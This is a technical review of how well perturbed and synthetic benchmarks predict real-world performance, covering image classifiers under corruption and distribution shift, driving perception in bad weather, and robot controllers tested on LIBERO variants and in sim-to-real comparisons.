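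A classifier can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate than one with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues tested models trained on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes. When the test used the worst of several neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same kind of network without this training.

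### Whether robustness to corruption carries over

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including image corruptions, adversarial examples and seven natural shifts, which are sets of unedited images that differ from those in the original test. Among ordinary models, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on the new photos very well. The fitted line explained nearly all the variance on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet.

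They then examined whether models with special training or extra data that had high effective robustness on corrupted images also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24, or about 6% of the variance. The correlation between effective robustness on adversarial examples and on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Several models did far better on corrupted images than their clean scores predicted, but no better than predicted on new photos. The other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

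However, models showed little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the best results were only one or two points above the line, and sampling error matters more when differences are so small. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many corruptions. Some, such as brightness and one type of blur, tracked the new test sets better than others, although training on them did not make models substantially more robust to new photos.

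In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) aimed to challenge the idea that synthetic tests are poor predictors of performance on real images. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and 1,000 naturally blurry photos. They also used Google StreetView pictures of shops, which a model had to sort by type of business. The table shows ResNet-50's error rates in per cent, with and without AugMix, a method that applies random combinations of simple edits to the training images. The edits do not include ImageNet-C's corruptions.

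| | Ordinary training | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photos, 200 classes | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Renditions of the same classes | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| Shops in North America | 27.2 | 26.6 |
| Shops in France | 56.7 | 55.4 |

AugMix, which also improves results on ImageNet-C, reduced errors on renditions by 5 points. Combining it with a second method reduced them by almost 11 points but didn't improve results on standard photos. Nothing the team tried helped much with French shops, where the error rate was about twice as high as in North America. French buildings and shop signs look different, and a model doesn't learn those differences from images with added noise or changed colours. The methods also helped little on a clothing dataset that varied the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the clothing was hidden.

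Every general approach that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the blurry photos: larger models, more varied training images, pretraining on more data, and self-attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of an image. The team concluded that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real-world robustness. That conclusion seems too broad, given the results on the French shops and because the blurry photos cover only one kind of damage. Larger models also tend to be more accurate on clear photos, so some of the agreement between the two tests may reflect that higher accuracy.

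### How the findings fit together

*Accuracy on the Line* tested more than 3,000 trained models and found that clean accuracy alone often predicts most of the ranking. With scores converted to a scale similar to log odds, a straight-line fit to clean accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance on ImageNetV2 across 219 models. The same kind of fit explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years, where a model's score was its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst.

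This agrees with Taori and colleagues, and it doesn't rule out the transfer that Hendrycks and colleagues found. *Accuracy on the Line* mostly compares raw scores, which range widely because the collection includes very weak and very strong models. Taori and colleagues' correlation of 0.24 is about departures from the line. Suppose models' scores on new photos have a standard deviation of 8 points and typically depart from the line by 1 point. The line then explains 1 − 1²/8², or 98%, of the variance in scores, even if a synthetic test can't predict the departures at all.

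If two leading models differ by half a point on the clean test, their order can easily reverse on new photos when each model's accuracy there is a point away from what its clean score predicts. A corruption test would help in choosing between them only if it predicted those deviations.

The answer seems to depend on the kind of shift. The photos in ImageNetV2 resemble the originals, so coping well with blur is little help to a model there. Renditions and blurry photos change textures and fine detail, as many corruptions do. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that one of Hendrycks and colleagues' training methods gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. So the two groups agree on that result and differ mainly in how far they generalise from it.

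The linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy does not always hold. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, *Accuracy on the Line* found that clean accuracy explained only 44% of the variance in accuracy on test images with random noise added independently to each pixel. Neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to be similar, and when the noise had the same pattern of similarities, the figure rose to 93%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the relationship negative, so that models with higher clean scores do worse on shifted data.

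Scores on ImageNet-A depart from the line in a different way. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50, which was used to filter the images, scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ordinary photos of the same classes came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. These larger gaps are easier to distinguish from sampling error. By the usual formula for the difference between two accuracies, a one-point gap near 90% on 10,000 ordinary photos is 2.4 standard errors, while an eight-point gap near 50% on ImageNet-A is almost ten.

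Filtering a large pool of new images can therefore add real separation between models, while discarding easy items from an existing test, as SMART does, can't. But the steep rise also means that models were quickly closing the gap on ImageNet-A, the filtered test, while making slow progress on the newly collected photos in ObjectNet and ImageNetV2.

### Tests of newer models

All of these results predate current vision models, many of which are trained on billions of web images. Researchers still use the old tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C to evaluate CLIP, a type of model trained to match pictures with captions. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) extends tests on naturally difficult images to models that answer questions about pictures.

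Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C is no longer a good test of robustness. Web images include plenty of blur, noise and compression, so a good score may show only that a model has seen such damage before. In their tests, newer models' ImageNet-C scores were also too close to rank the models easily. They designed six more unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a photo as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 models on them.

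Scores varied much more on LAION-C than on other tests of this type. Across nine models trained on the same web collection, the standard deviation was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on the other tests. This comparison probably overstates how well LAION-C separates models, because the 27-point figure covers all the levels of distortion. The designers chose levels that take accuracy from almost perfect down to guessing, so some of the spread may come from the levels rather than the models.

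The distorted images contain enough information to be classified correctly. When Li and colleagues trained one model on the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. A few years earlier, people had been far better than models on distorted images. The models' mistakes still differed from people's, so an evaluator can't rely on human judgement to predict which images a model will get wrong.

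None of this shows that LAION-C predicts failures in use better than ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues call LAION-C a proxy for unforeseen challenges, which makes sense if a developer wants to know how a model handles something it has never seen. But a company whose customers often send blurry phone photos, and rarely mosaics like those in LAION-C, needs a model that can read blurry photos, whether or not it learned to from blurry training images.

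Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, come closer to testing predictive validity. They evaluated 44 models, from AlexNet to recent image-and-text models, on nine synthetic corruptions at two severities. They also tested the same models on real photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen or printed on paper. These photographs were taken under many combinations of lighting and camera settings.

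The researchers used a formula fitted to other model families to forecast each model's accuracy on the rephotographed pictures. They made one forecast from clean accuracy alone and another from clean accuracy plus results on the corrupted images. The table gives the average forecast error in percentage points.

| | Clean accuracy only | With corruption results | Improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
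| Pictures on a screen | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 (0.7 to 4.4) |
| Printed pictures | 6.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 (1.5 to 6.9) |

The corruption results improved forecasts for model families not used in the fitting, which is evidence of incremental validity. The clean score alone was not enough here, although it had predicted ImageNetV2 well. Some of the gain may come from the models' confidence on undamaged images, which the second forecast also used. The comparison also covers only the milder camera settings, under which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy (51 of 162 settings for printed pictures).

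Wei and colleagues also tried to predict which pictures a model would misclassify once someone rephotographed them from a screen or a printout. They took pictures that the model classified correctly and ranked them by the probability it gave the right class under synthetic corruption. The 20% with the lowest probabilities included 67% of the later failures on screens and 45% of those on paper. When pictures were ranked by the model's confidence on the clean versions instead, the lowest 20% included 58% and 36% of the failures. A random 20% would include 20% of them on average. Under the harshest settings for printed pictures, the ranking was hardly better than chance.

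These results support a narrower version of Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion. Synthetic corruptions can predict failures when the real change also degrades the image, as rephotographing does. These results don't overturn Taori and colleagues' finding about ImageNetV2, whose new photos are ordinary pictures of different objects.

### Practical datasets and new hospitals

A company that uses an image classifier usually trains it further on its own images. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, checked whether models with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better after this training. They trained 19 models on each of six datasets that experts had assembled for practical tasks. The table covers the models with ImageNet accuracy above 70%. The last column shows how many points the score on the practical task rose, on a 0–100 scale,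 for every 10-point increase in ImageNet accuracy.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

With so few models, the correlations are imprecise, but most of the gains are tiny. When Fang and colleagues included the weaker models, the relationships looked much stronger. Clean accuracy was again better at separating very weak models from good ones than at ranking the good ones.

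At least for eye disease, models still had room to improve, so the flat results weren't caused by every model scoring near the maximum. The researchers checked this by submitting models to the public competition that the dataset came from. The winning entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians. With extra data and larger images, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152 reached 0.890, so choosing the larger network didn't help. Varying the colours and shapes in the training images added about 0.03 by itself.

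Earlier work had found that ImageNet progress carried over well to 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 came from the web, mostly through image searches, as ImageNet did. Their results also don't contradict *Accuracy on the Line*, because *Accuracy on the Line* mostly compares two test sets for the same task. Scores on everyday photos can predict results on other everyday photos but be poor predictors of results on images of retinas. Fang and colleagues did not test whether ImageNet-C or ImageNet-A scores would have predicted better.

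Even a clean test on the right task can fail to predict results at a new site. *Accuracy on the Line* includes the Camelyon17 dataset, in which a model decides whether a small patch of tissue contains breast cancer. Researchers trained models on slides from some hospitals, then tested them on new slides from those hospitals and from one the models had never seen. Models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from random guessing, to 95% at the new one.

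Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which seems to account for much of the problem. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so chance differences between runs don't fully explain it. Heavily varying the training images reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. A buyer who looked only at results from the familiar hospitals would see equally good models, some of which would be useless at the new site. A harder test that imitated differences in staining could be very valuable, but the study didn't check whether scores on such a test predict results at the new hospital. Testing the candidates on a few hundred labelled patches from that hospital would be a safer way to choose.

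### Real and simulated bad weather

Driving is one of the few areas where researchers have compared synthetic corruptions with the real conditions they are meant to imitate. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They ran the models on Cityscapes test images altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at medium severity, and on ACDC, a set of real photos taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

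| Synthetic test | Real conditions | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. The other rows give reason for more caution. An evaluator choosing a system for a foggy region would learn little from the fog test and more from the frost test. Synthetic snow worked best even though it doesn't look much like real snow to a person, so how realistic the images look is a poor guide to which tests to trust.

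The study also doesn't report how well the models' scores on clear scenes predicted their results in bad weather, so general ability alone might explain the correlation of 0.76. Wei and colleagues' method, which compares forecasts made with and without the corruption results, would show whether it does. Agnihotri and colleagues' data may already be enough to apply it.

Synthetic fog may do badly because ImageNet-C adds it as a pattern over a flat picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. Driving simulations usually account for depth and scene layout, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a recent example with adjustable fog, rain, snow and darkness, which can be combined up to three at a time. In its images, fog covers a distant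 line of trees before it covers a nearby signal pole. This looks more like the ACDC photos, but a correlation like those in the table would be better evidence.

Researchers disagree about how much simulated tests can show. *S2R-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for self-driving systems, argues that tests with simulated sensor problems cannot establish real-world robustness. Given the result for snow, this is too strong a claim about ranking, but it is more convincing about absolute failure rates. Even with a correlation of 0.87, we can't tell how often a system will encounter a pedestrian in a snowstorm or how often it will fail to detect one.

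Test tracks have a similar problem with artificial rain. According to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), testers usually describe the rain by its nominal intensity or by a measurement at a single point, which makes it hard to match a test to real weather. The paper proposes measuring the rain along the path between the sensor and the target, and adjusting for how many points a lidar (a laser scanner) detects on the target and how strongly they reflect. This would help match sensor readings on the track to those in real rain. To find out whether failures on the track also predict failures in real rain, testers would have to run several driving systems in both settings and compare which ones fail.

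## Controllers and robots: disturbed simulations and real trials

A robot's mistakes carry over because each movement changes the situation it faces next, whereas an image classifier's error on one photo doesn't affect the next. *Flex-π* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robot arms, points out that a robot with a 90% chance of success at each of eight stages completes the whole task only 43% of the time. A disturbance that slightly lowers the success rate at each stage can therefore greatly lower the final score.

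A controller, or policy, is software that determines how a robot or other physical system should move. At each step it receives information about the state, such as the robot's joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, and outputs an action, such as a force to apply at a joint. Many controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going well.

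Controllers are mostly trained and tested in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot and the objects around it would move. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that for many real-world problems nobody can build a perfectly accurate simulator. Evaluators therefore disturb simulations to check whether a controller can handle unexpected conditions, and also to spread out the scores. Some of these simulations, unlike most of the text benchmarks, can be compared with results from real machines.

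### What evaluators disturb

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces more than 60 simulated tasks in which an evaluator can disturb almost every part of the process. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier collection, the Real-World RL suite, which added delays and other difficulties.

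| What changes | Example in a simulator | Possible real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Random errors in the joint angles | A worn or badly calibrated sensor |
| Actions | A slightly different force from the one chosen | Imprecise motors |
| Rewards | Random errors in the reward | Faulty measurement of success |
| Physical parameters | Stronger gravity or longer legs | An inaccurate simulator |
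| Timing | Actions that take effect several steps late | A slow network or computer |
| Scene | A table further away, or a second arm that interferes | A different workplace |

The disturbances can be random or adversarial. In one test, Gu and colleagues had a language model choose false sensor readings for a simulated four-legged robot. These readings hurt the robot's performance more than random errors did, and frequent attacks hurt it more than rare ones.

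The timing of the disturbance also matters. A disturbance during training tests whether an algorithm can learn to cope with it, while one that starts afterwards tests whether a finished controller can cope with something it wasn't trained on. Gu and colleagues found that performance on a running task fell faster when the disturbance started after training. Disturbing the rewards matters only during training, because a finished controller no longer uses them. One algorithm did better when it trained with disturbances than without them, so a disturbed score isn't always lower than a clean one.

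Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two algorithms on four tasks, from swinging up a pole to making a humanoid walk. Performance fell as they delayed sensor readings or actions by up to 20 steps. Delayed rewards did much less harm, and on most tasks performance didn't drop significantly until the delay reached about 100 steps. These results help a developer decide which delays to fix first, but they don't help much with ranking algorithms, since the study compared only two and focused on how far each one's performance fell.

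In *MSK-Bench*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer change in ranking. They trained four algorithms to control a simulated human body with 416 muscles on 22 tasks, such as squatting, running and climbing stairs. The table shows the two best. The first row gives the success rate in per cent under ordinary conditions, and the others give an average over several strengths of each disturbance.

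| | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 52.0 | 48.4 |
| Errors in sensor readings | 43.4 | 38.1 |
| Errors in actions | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Changes in muscle strength | 34.8 | 39.8 |

DynSyn-SAC was ahead under ordinary conditions and with faulty sensors, but behind with the other two disturbances. An evaluator who tested only one kind of disturbance could have found either algorithm more robust, depending on which kind they chose. The gaps are small, though, and the study gives no margins of error, so some of the reversals could be due to chance. The disturbed scores also aren't fully separate from the clean one, because each is an average that includes the undisturbed result with a weight of about a tenth.

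The choice of tasks mattered even more. DynSyn-SAC succeeded in 81% of attempts at walking, running and similar tasks, compared with 41% for DepRL. On tasks that involved objects or difficult ground, DepRL succeeded in 51% of attempts and DynSyn-SAC in 31%. A buyer would therefore learn more from testing controllers on the tasks they are meant to perform than from adding noise to other tasks.

### Sticky actions in Atari games

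Evaluators have also used noise to stop controllers from succeeding by memorisation. Researchers often test reinforcement learning on old Atari video games, which run in an emulator. The same starting point and sequence of button presses always produce the same game, so a program can search for a good sequence, store it and replay it without looking at the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommended "sticky actions" to prevent this. At each step, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a stored sequence has 20 actions, each different from the one before, the chance that all 20 take effect as planned is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first unplanned repeat, the game may no longer match the stored sequence, and a program that ignores the screen can't adjust.

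The researchers tested one such program, which they called the Brute. It could compete with proper learning algorithms in the predictable version of the games but did much worse with sticky actions. The noise separated the programs by the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, which was reacting to what happens in a game.

Sticky actions can serve this purpose without resembling a real fault. But we can't use the size of the drop to predict how well a controller would work with a real joystick that sometimes jams, because real jams may last longer or occur at particular moments.

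### Why the size of a disturbance matters

A standard calculation from control engineering shows how the ranking of two controllers can reverse when the same disturbance gets stronger. A feedback controller measures an error, such as a drone's tilt, and acts to correct it. If the correction arrives too late, the drone may already be swinging back, and the correction makes the swing worse.

Engineers analyse this by following waves of different frequencies around the feedback loop. At the crossover frequency, a wave comes back at the same strength. The phase margin is how much further the wave could lag at that frequency, measured as an angle, before the corrections would start to sustain the swing instead of damping it. A delay of T seconds adds a lag of T times the frequency, so

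tolerated delay = phase margin / crossover frequency,

with the margin in radians and the frequency in radians per second. This assumes a linear system with a single crossover frequency.

Controller A has a phase margin of 60 degrees, or 1.047 radians, and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second. It tolerates a delay of 1.047/10 seconds, or 105 milliseconds. Controller B has a margin of only 30 degrees but a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second, so it tolerates 131 milliseconds. B tolerates a longer delay because it reacts more slowly, so the same delay is a smaller fraction of each oscillation.

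| Added delay | A's remaining margin | B's remaining margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60° | 30° |
| 50 ms | 31° | 19° |
| 87 ms | 10° | 10° |
| 120 ms | None (unstable) | 2.5° |

Controller A has more margin left than B when the delay is below 87 milliseconds, and less when it is above. At 120 milliseconds A fails and B doesn't, so an evaluator who tests there to get a clear difference would choose B. That result is correct for a delay of 120 milliseconds, but if the real delay is about 50, B is the wrong choice.

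Testing against the worst possible disturbance has a similar drawback. Rigter explains that a controller designed for the worst case can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to do better in a very unlikely one. A ranking based on worst cases will favour such a controller. This is probably wrong for a parcel-sorting robot that can try again, but it may be right for a self-driving car, where Rigter argues that people would accept a slower or less versatile vehicle to avoid a catastrophe.

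### LIBERO and its disturbed versions

Many current robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and output movements. The most common test for them is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Evaluators usually run four groups of ten tasks, with 50 starting arrangements per task, for a total of 2,000 attempts.

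LIBERO is close to saturation. *Flex-π* lists about a dozen models with average success rates between 97% and 99.2%. One reason is that the test closely resembles the training material. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) examined one group of ten tasks and found that the target object's starting position never changed in six of them and moved by at most 1.9 centimetres in the other four. All the positions were within 5 millimetres of those in LIBERO's training demonstrations.

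A model can therefore do well by repeating a learned movement, much as the Brute did in Atari games. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found direct signs of this. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same movement as before.

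LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the surroundings or the task. Changing the task also changes the goal, so it isn't a perturbation in the usual sense. Three models that scored above 90% on LIBERO (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) failed almost completely when the objects' positions or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of attempts with moved objects in one group of tasks, where the other two scored zero.

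Two scores of zero don't separate models any better than two scores of 98%. LIBERO-PRO tests can also use few attempts. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses 200 for each combination of task group and disturbance. With that many attempts, two models with success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

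In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 variants using seven kinds of change: object layout, camera position, the robot's starting pose, instructions, lighting, background and image noise. Some models ranked differently on these variants. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of π0 and π0-Fast, two related models that produce movements differently.

| | π0 | π0-Fast |
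|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| All disturbed tasks | 53.6 | 61.6 |
| Changed camera position | 13.8 | 65.1 |
| Changed starting pose | 6.0 | 21.6 |
| Changed lighting | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| Changed background | 81.4 | 73.2 |

π0-Fast overtook π0 mainly because it coped much better with a moved camera. A factory that bolts its cameras in place but gets a lot of sunlight would have reason to prefer π0. The overall score weights each kind of change by the number of variants in the benchmark, and nobody chose those numbers to match how often cameras or lamps move in a workplace.

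A small drop can also be misleading. Rewording the instructions lowered success less than most other changes, but this doesn't show that the models understand language well. When Fei and colleagues left the instructions blank, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, hardly changed on one group of tasks. The model had coped with the new wording because it was barely using the instructions.

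### The latest scores, and a fault in the instructions

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly since 2025. The table combines percentage scores from *Flex-π*, *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026). OpenVLA-OFT scored highest in the original study among models not trained on disturbed tasks.

| | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip-Context | 99.2 | 91.4 |
| Flex-π | 98.4 | 88.6 |
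| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 99.0 | 82.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 80.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 70.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 |

The models' scores span 2.4 points on the clean LIBERO tasks and almost 22 on the disturbed LIBERO-Plus tasks. On LIBERO, the 0.7-point gap between Fast-WAM and π0.5 is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 leads by 15 points, far more than sampling error could explain. The harder version therefore separates models that the original can't. But the best model already scores above 90% on LIBERO-Plus, so it too may soon need to be made harder.

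Fei and colleagues divided the variants into five levels of difficulty based on the success rates of four models. The levels also seem to reflect difficulty for newer systems. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a success rate of 80.4% at the easiest level and 53.3% at the hardest for a model that was not one of those four.

Some of the difficulty comes from a software fault that has nothing to do with robots. Users had already reported the fault when Ide and colleagues investigated it. In 8,493 of the 10,030 variants, the software adds technical details to the instruction, so a model might receive a request to put the soup in the basket followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised the success rates of two versions of a small model, SmolVLA, by 18 to 52 points, depending on the version and the group of tasks. The other eight models' success rates changed by at most 8.2 points.

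The faulty instructions add construct-irrelevant difficulty, unless the robot's real instructions will contain similar stray words. Even though it had trained on LIBERO-Plus data, one of the SmolVLA versions succeeded in only 7.3% of attempts at one group of tasks with the faulty instructions, compared with 59.0% with the corrected ones. Both versions could follow instructions, since they switched to a different task when asked, but they were very sensitive to extra words. Adding two ordinary words to clean instructions lowered one model's success rate by 76 percentage points.

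*ELMO* (2026) and *Flex-π* both correct the fault in their own tests, but *Flex-π* takes the scores of several older models from the original study, so its tables mix corrected and uncorrected results. The 3.2-point gap between π0.5 and MachEmbodied-U0 in the table above is smaller than the largest effect of the fault on the eight less sensitive models, so a comparison across papers can't establish whether π0.5 or MachEmbodied-U0 is more robust.

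### Changes of order that are mostly noise

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in the same set-up under 22 disturbances at three strengths. The disturbances affected images, instructions, the robot's actions and its sense of its own position. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%.

The researchers stress that the disturbed tests rank the models differently. CogACT, for example, rose from fifth place to third. But on 200 clean attempts, it had trailed two of the models it overtook by only one point, and the standard error of such a gap is more than two points. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between clean and disturbed scores is 0.88. The disturbed tests mostly kept the order and helped separate models whose clean scores were too close to rank. For example, GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% on clean tasks, but 57% and 50% on disturbed ones.

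The effects of individual disturbances varied much more. For each disturbance, the table shows the lowest and highest percentages of their clean success rates that the seven models kept.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed actions | 42 | 59 |
| Partly hidden camera view | 23 | 44 |
| Motion blur | 2 | 69 |
| Distracting instructions | 0.4 | 72 |

Delays lowered every model's score by a similar proportion, so a delay test would reduce the scores without changing the ranking much. Distracting instructions made two models, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA, fail almost every time even at the mildest setting, while the other five kept most of their original success rate. If a robot's users talk about other things while giving it orders, that result is more useful than the average over all 22 disturbances. Ten of the 22 affect the camera images and only two change the physical scene, so the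 average mainly reflects how well a model copes with bad images.

### Moved objects and unchanged models

A low score on a disturbed task can mean that the task has become impossible, for instance because an object is out of reach. To guard against this, Ide and colleagues moved target objects by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the positions at which a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. This is the reverse of adversarial filtering, which keeps the items that models fail. Of 50 combinations of task and position, 27 remained.

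Two models with nearly equal scores on the standard positions differed widely when objects were moved. X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8% to 22.1%, while π0.5's fell from 98.2% to 89.5%. Choosing positions with one model could favour systems that resemble it, so the researchers repeated the selection with each of the other models in turn. Whichever model they used, success was never higher with moved objects than with the standard positions. A second set of 50 new combinations, 45 of which remained after the model's selection, again showed a gap of about 67 points.

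Disturbed tests may also help developers compare versions of one system. When the researchers trained π0.5 further on single tasks, its standard score on one task stayed at 100%, but its success rate with moved objects fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. A developer who checked only the standard score would have missed this loss. It would matter in a kitchen, where people put things down in different places, but not on a production line that delivers each part to the same spot.

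Results also depended on how many movements the models carried out before looking again. These models plan several movements at once and carry out some of them between looks. By default, π0.5 carries out 50, which takes 2.5 seconds in LIBERO. When Ide and colleagues reduced this to 10, its success rate rose from 85.7% to 98.2% with objects in their standard positions and from 40.2% to 89.5% with moved objects. X-VLA's results barely changed when its default of 30 was reduced to 10. With standard positions, X-VLA scored higher than π0.5 at the default settings, 99.0% to 85.7%, but the two scored about the same when both carried out 10 movements at a time.

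In SimplerEnv, another simulator, every configuration did worst at the shortest setting tested, so looking more often isn't always better. A ranking from either simulator therefore applies to a model with the settings tested, and someone who deploys the model with different settings can't rely on that ranking.

### Comparing simulators with real robots

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether a simulator ranks controllers correctly. They scanned a laboratory to build a virtual copy, then tested how well nine navigation models drove a small wheeled robot to a given point in both the real and virtual laboratories. Their sim-vs-real correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the models' results in the simulator and in reality. It equals 1 if the paired results lie exactly on a rising straight line, even if every model does much worse in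 reality.

With the settings used in a 2019 competition, the coefficient for success rates was 0.18. The simulator let robots slide along walls after hitting them, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut, but a real robot usually stops when it hits a wall. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the coefficient rose to 0.844.

With only nine models, the 95% intervals are wide, about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first figure and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The second figure is also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers knew the real results when they looked for better settings. But the sliding convincingly explains the poor match, and removing the shortcut required a more accurate simulator. Making the simulation harder by adding random errors to the sensor readings would not have removed it.

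In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to robot arms with SIMPLER. Besides the Pearson correlation, they used mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they found the other policies that the simulator misranked against it and took the largest gap in real success rates among those pairs, or zero if there were none. They then averaged these values over all policies.

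This measure can be more useful than a rank correlation. In an invented example, three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real attempts. If a simulator swaps the first two, the largest gap between misranked policies is 5 points for each of them and zero for the third, so the average is 3.3 points. If it swaps the last two, their gaps are 45 points each and the average is 30. Both simulators swap one neighbouring pair and have the same rank correlation, but a buyer who trusts the second might end up with a far worse robot.

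The SIMPLER team compared two ways of handling the visual differences between simulated and real scenes. The first made the simulation look like the real workplace by placing photographs of it behind the simulated objects and matching the objects' surfaces. The second varied the lighting, backgrounds, table surfaces and surrounding objects, and averaged the results. Both tracked real performance, but the matched scenes did so more closely overall, with an average Pearson correlation of about 0.92 over three kinds of task for one of the robots.

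That comparison is the most direct evidence available on whether to disturb a simulation or make it more realistic, and it favours realism. But it covers only about half a dozen policies, too few for a precise correlation. The varied scenes also weren't meant to be especially difficult, so a test designed to be hard could do better or worse.

SIMPLER also found that changes such as new lighting or a different table surface affected policies in the simulator much as they did in reality. This is some evidence that a simulator resembling the real workplace can help predict which changes will cause trouble there. Such predictions are less certain for LIBERO, whose kitchens and tables aren't copies of any real place.

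### Real trials and more realistic simulations

Real trials are slow, which limits how well anyone can check a simulator. An evaluator would need about 440 attempts per policy to distinguish true success rates of 85% and 80% at the usual 95% level, but published comparisons often use 20. In *Flex-π*, three models had to unzip a soft bag, put pens in it and close it again. The new model succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, π0.5 in 4 and ManiFlow in 1. The gap between the first two is only 1.4 standard errors.

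Another task in the same study gave a clearer result. The robot had to repair its own gripper, which involved fitting a screw with less than two millimetres to spare. The new model completed more than half of its 20 attempts, and π0.5 completed none. The two had been 1.5 points apart on LIBERO and 2.9 points apart on LIBERO-Plus. Both benchmarks ranked the models correctly for this task, but the gaps in scores didn't show how large the real difference would be. One pair of models isn't enough to tell whether LIBERO-Plus, the disturbed version, predicts real results any better than LIBERO.

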